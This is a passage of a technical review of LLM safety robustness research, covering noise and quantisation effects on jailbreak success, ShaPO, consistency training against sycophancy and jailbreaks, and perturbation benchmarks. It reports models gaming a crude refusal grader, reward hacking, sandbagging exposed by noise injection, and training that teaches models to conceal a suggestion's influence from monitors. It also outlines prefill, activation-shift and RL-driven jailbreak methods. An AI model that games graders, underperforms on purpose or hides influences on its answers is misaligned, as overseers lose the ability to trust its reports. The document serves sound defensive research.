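On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, ZO on all layers likewise had little effect under weight noise. At σ = 2, it lowered the ASR from 11.6% to 11.1% as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and from 25.2% to 24.9% as measured by Llama Guard 3. Under the strongest activation noise, it lowered the ASR more, by 2.2 and 3.2 percentage points respectively.

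### The size of the noise in training and testing

The theorem assumes that the training step uses the same noise scale as the gap it reduces. For the layer-specific runs, Liu and colleagues used training noise between 0.0008 and 0.0012. They give the scale of their test noise as 1 to 3, without a unit.

The test noise levels, such as σ = 2, cannot be plain standard deviations, because noise that large would destroy the model's performance. Tice, Kreer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all the weights of several models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that performance typically drops to zero above a standard deviation of 0.01 (*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, 2024). If the unit is a thousandth, noise of σ = 2 moves a typical weight by 0.002, about twice as far as the training noise does. The average gap would then be about four times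 as large in testing as in training.

The unit also seems to vary between experiments. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, σ = 2 raises perplexity from 7.6 to 22.5 in one set of results and only to 12.4 in another, although the models are almost identical without noise. The layer choices in the second set can be compared with each other, but not with the FO model in the first.

### Why rounding is not just another kind of noise

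*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that four-bit quantisation can change refusals in ways that random noise of the same size does not. Of the three models tested, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, two changed their behaviour, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B became safer, complying with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a test that forced it to begin its reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, according to a grading model, and human labels suggested a larger increase.

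Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with Gaussian noise of equal size or with shuffled copies of the errors. These replacements moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling the errors up or down scaled that change almost proportionally.

If a response changes sign when the error does and grows in proportion to it, the response comes from a slope rather than from curvature. The effect of a slope cancels out in the average gap, and training that reduces only the curvature of the loss would leave the slope in place. This may be why Liu and colleagues' results look so different under quantisation than under weight noise.

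Rounding may explain why W4A16 results vary widely among models that behave almost identically before quantisation. A tiny update can push a weight across a rounding boundary and change its rounded value by a whole quantisation level. Ten zeroth-order (ZO) training steps could therefore change the attack success rate (ASR) by altering the rounding errors, without making the model any more robust.

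Some of the differences may be chance. In Kaya's experiments, even 8-bit quantisation changed the grading model's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rate did not change significantly. On 300 prompts, 10% would be 30 changed verdicts. If each were equally likely to go either way, a net change of five or six would be typical, which is close to the seven successes that the ZO steps removed under W4A4, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. But Kaya used forced openings, which put many replies close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, so verdicts on ordinary requests probably change less often.

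### ShaPO and the worst case

Random noise mostly misses the few steep directions in which a small change can destroy a model's refusals. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, give a bound that shows how little protection average robustness provides in those directions. Consider a system that adds fresh noise of scale σ to its weights before answering, and suppose its average safety score is p. If someone then moves the underlying weights by a distance D in any direction, the score stays above

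Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee is 0.61 at D = 0.003 and only 0.24 at D = 0.006. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, random noise of that scale moves the weights a total distance of about 260. The guarantee thus runs out at distances tens of thousands of times shorter than the noise that the model withstands.

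ShaPO, a method by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, therefore trains against the worst case, but only in part of the network. It minimises

max_{‖ε_S‖ ≤ ρ} f(θ + ε_S),

where ε_S may change only a chosen set S of safety-relevant weights.

To find those weights, Yang and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates safe from unsafe replies using last-layer activations. The probe gives a direction in activation space. Each neuron in the feed-forward blocks adds a fixed vector to the activations when it fires. They select the 1% of neurons whose vectors have the largest dot products, positive or negative, with the probe's direction. In a preliminary test, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in loss.

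Training then works like SAM, except that it perturbs only the selected weights. The update still changes the whole model. To save time, the method perturbs weights only at every fifth step and trains normally in between. For Llama-3-8B, the simpler version of ShaPO still took 89 minutes, compared with 46 for ordinary preference training.

The underlying loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference-alignment method, or one of its variants. A second version of ShaPO takes its preferences from a separate reward model instead of relying only on the labels in the data. Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

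On HarmBench requests, Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 41.0% after DPO and 0.5% after ShaPO, as graded by the model MD-Judge. However, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels, reached 2.0% without perturbing any weights. The rates are multiples of 0.5 points, so the test probably used 200 prompts, and the difference between ShaPO and Dr.DPO would be three replies.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of the weight perturbation by adding it to plain DPO on Llama-3-8B. These are the ASRs by MD-Judge:

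| Weights perturbed in training | Requests like the training data | Four other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Safety-relevant selection | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Perturbing only the safety-relevant weights lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on unfamiliar requests by 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for perturbing all the weights. Targeting those weights therefore lowered it by only a further 0.5 points, or 1 point when graded by a second model, from NVIDIA. On requests like the training data, targeted perturbation did slightly worse than no perturbation when graded by MD-Judge. Most of the headline improvement must come from something else, probably combining ShaPO with the Dr.DPO loss.

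Yang and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in Llama-3-8B, which was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. If the clean loss stayed the same, the fall from 9.5 to 6.2 would let the weights move about 23% further in the direction of greatest curvature before the loss reached a given limit. But Dr.DPO also reduced the eigenvalue without perturbing the weights, so a flatter loss surface may partly be a by-product of better safety training.

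The two methods are hard to compare directly. Liu and colleagues measured safety under perturbed weights, but they trained for very few steps, and against average noise. ShaPO targets the directions that matter most, but its main experiments measure the attack success rate (ASR) only at unperturbed weights. These experiments show better safety on new kinds of requests and leave the gap under weight noise or quantisation untested.

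### Noise and targeted shifts in activations

Liu and colleagues perturb weights but not activations during training, so any gain under activation noise has to carry over from the weight perturbations. At α = 0.10, the ZO steps on the proposed layers lowered the ASR by 1.2 points according to the HarmBench classifier, 2.3 according to Llama Guard 3 and 3.1 according to the refusal-phrase check. ZO steps on all layers also lowered the ASR by about a point, although the perplexity under the same noise stayed at 16.76. The ASR fell in each case, but by so little that different draws of noise could account for much of the change.

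Other work from 2025 supports the finding that activation noise weakens safety training. Kaya, and Liu and colleagues, both cite experiments by Shahani and colleagues in which this noise eroded models' refusals.

Noise can also remove other trained or prompted behaviour while leaving much of a model's knowledge intact. Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer school science questions badly, then gradually added noise to its weights. Its best accuracy with noise was almost twice its accuracy without noise, but only 3% higher when the model had normal instructions. Noise apparently disrupted the instruction to fail more easily than the knowledge needed to answer, which fits the idea that noise can remove refusals while leaving the model capable of harmful answers.

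A well-chosen perturbation can also make a model safer. *Panacea* (2025) describes a defence against fine-tuning on harmful examples. After the fine-tuning, the defence adds the weight perturbation that most increases the loss on harmful replies, which makes such replies less likely.

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study targeted shifts in activations instead of random noise. They measure how much less probable a model's original reply becomes after a shift, and use this to find directions in which its refusals are fragile. Small shifts in these directions can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Gu and colleagues attribute this to safety training that changes what the model says without changing its internal representations enough.

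Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training adds controlled shifts to the hidden states during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to give safe replies despite them. Unlike the ZO steps, it trains directly on perturbed activations. In the reported experiments, it made models more resistant to such shifts without a loss of general ability.

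## Matching behaviour across versions of a prompt

A jailbreak prompt can make a model comply with a request that it refuses when asked directly. A model may also answer a plain question correctly but agree with a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which is called sycophancy. In both cases the model behaves well on the original, or clean, prompt but badly on a wrapped prompt, which adds text to the clean one. Consistency training tries to close this gap by teaching the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one.

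### Copying the clean answer

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two ways of doing this. The simpler one is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. Before training, the developer runs the model on each clean prompt and saves its reply. The model then learns, through ordinary fine-tuning, to give that reply to the wrapped prompt. For a saved reply y, the loss is

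−log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt).

This is a perturbed loss that uses the model's own clean reply instead of a correct answer, so, like the second term of TRADES, it needs no labels. Averaged over the initial model's possible replies, it equals the KL divergence from the clean output distribution to the wrapped one, plus a constant, so it is lowest when the two distributions are the same. Because the developer saves the replies before training starts, the model cannot lower the loss by making its clean behaviour as bad as its wrapped behaviour.

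Using the model's own replies also keeps the training data up to date. When Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own replies, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

### Matching activations

The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares hidden states instead of replies. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

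‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg[h_θ₀,t,l(clean)]‖².

Here h is a hidden state, θ the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the bracketed term constant when the gradient is computed. The clean activations are therefore a fixed target, and training can reduce the loss only by moving the wrapped activations towards them. If both terms used the current weights and gradients flowed through both, training could also reduce the loss by moving the clean activations towards the wrapped ones, or by making the activations the same for every prompt.

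The loss compares hidden states only over the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts, because matching every position made the model's behaviour diverge. For example, if the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the loss compares the hidden states at the question's tokens.

To check that matching activations would help, Irpan and colleagues first tried it without training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on a clean question and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the wrapped question and overwrote the activations at every layer and prompt position with the recorded ones. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 65% when they overwrote only a single layer and 49% when they overwrote nothing. The 14% of failures with every layer overwritten may be ordinary mistakes, or cases where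 the model still picked up the suggestion while writing its reply, since they overwrote activations only in the prompt.

### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

Gemini 2.5 Flash had little sycophancy to remove. It avoided the suggested wrong answer on 86.0% of MMLU questions before training, 86.7% after ACT and 89.2% after BCT. Gemma 3 27B improved more, from 67.8% to about 80% with either method.

The methods differed much more on jailbreaks. The first two columns below give the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of jailbreak prompts, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered. DPO, the preference-training method, used the clean reply as preferred and the wrapped reply as rejected.

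| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT removed nearly all successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 prompts), but a 25-point fall in compliance is too large to be chance.

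The training data probably explain these refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean but answered when wrapped, so every saved reply was a refusal. A model could fit such data by learning to ignore role-play wrappers or by learning to refuse anything inside one. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers would distinguish these two behaviours. Irpan and colleagues left such requests out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that including them would reduce the refusals.

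### Training on the model's current replies

BCT trains only on text that the model wrote in reply to clean prompts. If a jailbreak still gets the model to begin with "Sure", BCT has given it no practice in recovering from there. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train instead on the replies that the model currently gives to wrapped prompts. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes how probable it would have found each token of the reply. For each token y_t, the method calculates

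δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log π_T(y_t | earlier tokens, clean prompt),

where π_θ is the model in training and π_T the teacher. Suppose the model opens its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, while the teacher gives these words probabilities of 1% and 99%. Then δ is 4.4 for "Sure" and −1.6 for "Sorry", so training makes "Sure" less likely and "Sorry" more likely. The average of δ is a KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from BCT's.

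Han and colleagues measure the average gap in sycophancy as the rate at which a model picks a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it, minus the rate at which it picks that answer without the suggestion. On-policy training cut this gap by 76% to 85% in three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and BCT cut it by 36% to 72%. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed, so the gap shrank because the models did better on wrapped prompts.

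For jailbreaks, both methods brought the ASR on a fixed set of attacks close to zero. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on 97% of new requests against undefended models and on almost none after on-policy training. The paper gives conflicting ASRs for BCT. The detailed results give an average of 5%, with 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. Only the detailed results are broken down by model, and they show a clear advantage for on-policy training on one model and a small one on another.

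On-policy training has a clearer advantage over BCT in preserving general ability. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was trained against sycophancy, BCT lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. After training against jailbreaks, BCT left the same model with single-digit accuracy on all three tests, so its low ASR there is not impressive. On-policy training preserved much more ability, but it needs more computation because the model has to write new replies at every step.

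### Matching attention and feed-forward activations

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which determines how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which then processes each position separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) matches these parts across prompts instead of the hidden states between layers. Attention consistency training (AttCT) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the clean and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) minimises one minus the cosine similarity of the MLP activations on the two prompts, so it ignores differences in overall size. Both methods train small matrices added to the attention part. Switching these matrices off recovers the original model, which provides the reference values for the clean prompt.

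Averaged over five models, AttCT left about 2% of the original gap on unfamiliar forms of sycophancy and MLPCT left 19%, both substantially better than BCT. ACT remained the best method on a second sycophancy test. On jailbreaks, AttCT's lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

All three activation methods failed against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". A language model's activations at one position depend only on the text up to that position, so words added after the request cannot change the activations at the request. The clean and wrapped activations there already match, so the loss there is zero. BCT, which trains on the reply itself, reduced the gap from prefill attacks to zero.

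Training against one perturbation can also make another gap larger. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from producing distressed replies after a user had rejected its work many times. The distress almost disappeared, but the jailbreak ASR rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. Using BCT on jailbreaks did not reliably help either, and left the model's jailbreak ASR at 51%. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to lower the same model's ASR on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, so the result depends heavily on the training data and settings.

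Gautam and colleagues report that every trained model scored within 0.02% of the original model on samples of two general tests. That is implausibly close for samples, so the figure may mean 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is two percentage points. Either way, any drop in performance was much smaller than the one Han and colleagues found for BCT on gpt-oss-20b.

### Matching only the behaviour that matters

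A model trained to copy whole clean replies learns what to mention as well as which answer to choose. The clean reply never mentions the user's suggestion, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. The model can therefore learn to stop mentioning the suggestion while still following it, which makes the suggestion's influence harder for a human or a monitoring program to notice.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this effect after BCT in both models they tested. On questions where a suggestion had changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the suggestion much less often than the original models did. Fine-tuning on clean prompts alone, as a control, did not have this effect.

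Their alternative matches only the rate of a chosen behaviour. For each question, the model writes 128 replies to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let T be 1 if a reply gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, and let p and p_ref be the average of T on the wrapped and clean prompts. Each reply to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p).

If the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one, a reply with that answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The reward is the same whether or not the reply mentions the suggestion.

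Rate matching reduced sycophancy on kinds of suggestion not used in training. The reduction was as large as BCT's in Llama 3.1 8B and larger in gpt-oss-20b, where BCT brought no overall improvement. Llama kept mentioning the suggestions about as often as before, and so did gpt-oss-20b, except on the kind used in training, which it mentioned less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but far more computation per question.

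### A penalty that pulls from both sides

These methods treat one version of the prompt as the reference and move the others towards it. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), has no reference. It minimises

mean(R) + λ · Var(R),

where the risks R are the average losses on the different versions. The variance falls when the worse versions improve, but also when the better ones deteriorate.

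Suppose a model has a risk of 0.1 on direct requests and 0.5 on jailbreak prompts. The mean is 0.3, and each risk is 0.2 from it, so the variance is 0.04. The table compares two changes that halve the gap.

| | Direct | Jailbreak | Mean | Variance | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Direct requests get worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
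| Jailbreak prompts get better | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

With λ = 5, the model scores better after it gets worse on direct requests, even though it has not improved on jailbreak prompts. To find where this begins, write the total for a better risk a and a worse risk b:

(a + b)/2 + λ(b − a)²/4.

As a rises, the total changes at a rate of ½[1 − λ(b − a)]. With a gap of 0.4, this rate is negative when λ exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5, so increasing a, the better risk, lowers the total. At λ = 5, this effect stops once the gap has shrunk to 0.2. A negative weight on the clean loss in a weighted sum causes the same problem, except that here the weight depends on the size of the gap.

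Improving the worse version always lowers the total more than worsening the better one by the same amount. But the second change may be easier to make, and training usually cannot change the two risks separately because both depend on the same weights. If the gradients of the two risks are perpendicular, a small gradient step raises the better version's risk once λ exceeds 2.5, as in the simple calculation. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, many changes help both versions, and the threshold rises to 7.5. With a cosine of −0.5, it falls to about 0.8.

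V-REx accepts a higher training risk to stop a network from relying on shortcuts. In its main illustration, a network classifies coloured images of digits, and in the training data colour predicts the label better than shape does. How well colour predicts the label varies between training sets, so a network that relies on colour has unequal risks across them. The penalty makes the network ignore colour, which raises its training risk but helps on test data where the relation between colour and label is reversed. A language model's low risk on direct harmful requests, however, usually comes from refusing them correctly rather than from a shortcut, so raising that risk has no benefit.

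Equalising risk is also the wrong goal when some versions are harder than others. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes a classifier that relies only on the right features but still has different losses in two environments, so V-REx does not learn it. A long prompt padded with irrelevant text may likewise be harder to answer than a short one, however well the model ignores the padding. According to the paper that introduced V-REx, the method can force equally bad predictions everywhere, even if some examples are easier.

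### Holding one side fixed

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, change V-REx so that the penalty no longer pushes the better version down. For each task they write some prompts whose answers a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions, and use these as the anchor. The other versions are open-ended, including jailbreak prompts, and a language model grades the replies. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), adds the penalty

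Σ (R_c − sg[R_anchor])²,

summed over the open-ended versions c. The stop-gradient makes the anchor's risk a constant in each step. In the example, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. Raising the anchor's risk would make the true gap smaller, but the penalty's gradient gives no reward for doing so.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. They then added either V-REx or AIR. The table shows group accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model got every version of the prompt right. The last column uses safety prompts generated by a different model and procedure.

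| Training | Safety | Moral dilemmas | Mathematics | Safety, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% | 34.31% | 64.60% | 13.73% |
| GRPO + V-REx | 35.40% | 7.15% | 60.71% | 8.82% |
| GRPO + AIR | 84.62% | 59.85% | 63.72% | 60.78% |

V-REx halved group accuracy on safety, while AIR raised it by 13 points. V-REx barely hurt performance on mathematics. Wang and colleagues say this is because a program can check most mathematics answers, so the versions differ little in how reliably they are graded.

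V-REx's 35.40% probably comes from a different calculation than the other safety figures in that column. Those all fit a test of 104 groups, but no whole number of groups out of 104 gives 35.40%. On the new safety prompts, where every figure fits a test of 102 groups, V-REx reduced the number of fully correct groups from 14 to 9, and AIR raised it to 62. The evidence that AIR helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much V-REx hurts.

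It is also uncertain whether V-REx did its damage by making the anchors worse, because the published accuracies combine anchors and open-ended prompts. The two-risk example may not be the whole explanation, because λ may have been too small. AIR used a λ of 0.0008, and if V-REx used the same value, the threshold of one over the gap would require a reward gap of 1,250. Safety rewards in the experiment range only from −2 to 3.75. The threshold does not carry over exactly, however, because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them.

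A separate test gives better evidence that the anchor is useful. Wang and colleagues replaced the grader for open-ended prompts with a crude check that gave full marks to any reply containing a refusal phrase. A model trained with GRPO alone learned to satisfy the check but did not become safer, according to an independent grader. When AIR was added, the model also satisfied the check, but the reliable signal from the anchors kept its behaviour much safer.

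AIR's anchor can still move because it shares weights with the open-ended versions, so a step that improves one can damage the other. If their gradients point in partly opposite directions, lowering the open-ended risk from 0.5 to 0.4 might raise the anchor's from 0.1 to 0.15. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The main training objective pushes the anchor's risk back down, but a full recovery isn't guaranteed. The program also recalculates the anchor's risk at every step, so if the anchor gets worse, the open-ended versions have a lower standard to meet.

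The other methods in this section differ in how firmly they fix the reference:

| Method | What it matches | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | the reply | replies saved before training |
| ACT, AttCT, MLPCT | activations or attention | the initial model |
| On-policy training | token probabilities | a frozen copy of the initial model |
| Rate matching | the rate of one behaviour | the current model on the clean prompt |
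| V-REx | risk | none |
| AIR | risk | the current model on the anchor |

The trained model's behaviour on clean prompts can deteriorate during training because its weights are being updated, whereas a frozen reference stays fixed. For rate matching, Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward for keeping the clean rate near its initial value, but they did not need it in their experiments.

### When the clean answer is wrong

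Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, whether or not that behaviour is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In models trained to be sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. The increase under ACT is fairly secure, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Under BCT it fell in 7 of 20, so the average increase could be due to chance.

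The same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. ACT lowered it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. In a separate comparison, training models on their own replies without pairing prompts lowered it by only 7.1 points, so most of the reduction from ACT and BCT probably came from the pairing.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which seldom gave sycophantic replies to clean prompts, while the deliberately trained models often did. It is unclear how, since the example clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned to open any such reply with approval. Across several consistency methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama but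 hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions.

The models also became more willing to help with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. None of the training had targeted this behaviour, so a developer who tested only the gap it was meant to reduce would have missed the change.

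Bad clean replies can be filtered out, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks, but a person or a grader has to recognise them, which brings back some of the labelling that consistency training was supposed to avoid. Filtering works well for refusals, which are easy to detect, and less well for a subtle factual error that the model makes on every version of a question.

### When the answer should change

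BCT also assumes that the added text is irrelevant, since it trains the model to answer as if the user had never written it. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Reckless advice would be wrong in both cases, but a good adviser would respond to the added sentence, perhaps by explaining why an emergency fund should not be gambled.

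In one jailbreak example from Han and colleagues, the clean prompt is a request for a phishing script, and the wrapped one is a request for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. They count the trained model's refusal of both as a success. That is right if the dialogue would help a real scammer, but many films contain such scenes, and the model would also refuse a screenwriter with an innocent purpose.

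If the right answers differ between versions of a prompt, a model forced to behave identically on them must make some errors. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves such a limit for predictions about different groups of people, and the argument carries over to prompts. Suppose the model ought to refuse 90% of requests in one format and 20% in another. If it refuses the same share q of both, its error rate is at least |q − 90%| on the first and |q − 20%| on the second, so the two rates add up to at least 70 percentage points whatever q is. At q = 90%, this minimum consists entirely of wrongly refused requests in the second format.

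A perturbation therefore belongs in consistency training only if the right behaviour is the same with and without it. Keeping the core request word for word does not guarantee this. "What is a safe dose of paracetamol?" needs a different answer if the user adds "for my two-year-old". A paraphrase, however, may meet the condition even if it changes every word.

Developers can check samples of their training pairs by hand and add pairs where the answer should change, with a separate correct reply for each version. They can also require less of the reply to match across versions. In the emergency fund example, rate matching could make reckless advice equally rare on both prompts while still letting the model discuss the user's appetite for risk.

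## Reading gaps reported in benchmarks

Two benchmark reports from 2026 each describe a loss of about 21% under perturbation, but the figures measure different things. One is the average share of their score that ten models lost, while the other is probably the largest drop, in percentage points, for any one model under any one perturbation. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know its unit, what it averages over and the clean score.

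### Average losses in AgentPerturb

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in real software applications, graded pass or fail. For each task, a language model wrote twelve altered versions, one for each combination of the four inputs and the three kinds of fault. A second model checked that every version could still be solved. If the alteration removed something essential, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

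Every model lost performance on both benchmarks:

| | Mean clean score | Mean perturbed score | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

The models lost more points on APEX-Agents but a larger share of their score on Toolathlon, where their initial scores were lower. The relative losses in the table are calculated from the mean scores, so models with high scores count for more. Averaging the ten models' relative losses instead gives about 21.6% for APEX-Agents and 29.9% for Toolathlon.

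Losses varied widely between models around the average. On APEX-Agents, they ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both had a clean score of 64.0, but Hunyuan lost 15.5% of it and Qwen lost 43.1%. Because their clean scores were equal, Qwen's loss was almost three times Hunyuan's in both points and percentages. Three of the researchers work for Tencent, which develops Hunyuan.

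The average also depends on the mix of perturbations. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than anything else, so a company whose users write complete requests might see a much smaller gap. Larger changes did not reliably do more damage. Rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan's score by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a nonexistent one lowered it by about 5. A false description causes no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

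Success rates also don't measure the extra computation a model uses to cope with a perturbation. Hunyuan's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, although the median hardly changed. Most of the increase came from a few runs that kept repeating steps without making progress.

### Worst cases in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* tests models on prompts with small changes that should not affect the right answer. The changes include typos, odd spacing, extra quotation marks or blank lines, an added persona or emotional appeal, and paraphrasing. The main results cover eight models on six multiple-choice tests.

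The main results give the drop under the most damaging perturbation in each group. This is a worst-case gap over a small set, and it can be much larger than the average. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the worst of six word-level changes but only 3.2 on average across the six. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points under the worst change and 5.5 on average. A stricter test would use the worst version of each question, which could widen the gaps but not narrow them.

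The largest drop in these results came from putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. This drop of 21.6 percentage points is probably the source of the headline figure of about 21%. The relative loss is 50%.

Part of that drop may come from the format of the replies. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same padding lowered the model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below random guessing. The scoring program accepts only an answer inside a special tag, so many replies probably contained no answer it could read.

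A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines disturbed the ranking most. Swapping two adjacent models counts as a change, so the 63% does not show that the order usually changed much.

### When the perturbed score is higher

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.75% with the clean prompt and 65.58% when the prompt included extra material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, a gap of −11.8 points. The most likely explanation is that the model performed below its full ability on the clean prompt.

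The same additions cost Qwen-32B 11.3 points on the same problems, so the average of the two signed gaps is close to zero.

A gap can also be large for a reason that has little to do with understanding the task. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied misplaced spaces into their programs, for example by splitting the word "number" in two, so the programs could not run even though the intended logic was often intact. This gap matters to anyone who needs working code, but it is weak evidence that the models had misunderstood the problems.

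### Two models with the same flip rate

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested four small models on 300 items each. The items were biomedical research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets to be classified by their stance on Covid vaccines. One perturbation added a false health claim to the prompt, with a warning that evidence did not support it. This lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The other replaced medical terms with everyday words and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

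The false claims changed about 19.5% of the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen (from 60% to 54%) and 8 points for GPT (from 66% to 58%). Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT changed more correct answers, while Qwen more often replaced one wrong answer with another. Replacing one wrong answer with another raises the flip rate but doesn't change accuracy.

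The published figures do not establish this. A flip rate of 19.5% is about 58 answers out of 300. If neither model exchanged one wrong answer for another, Qwen could have lost 38 correct answers and gained 20, and GPT could have lost 41 and gained 17. Those counts match both flip rates and both drops, yet the models differ by only three answers in each direction. Readers could check the claim if the counts of each kind of change were published.

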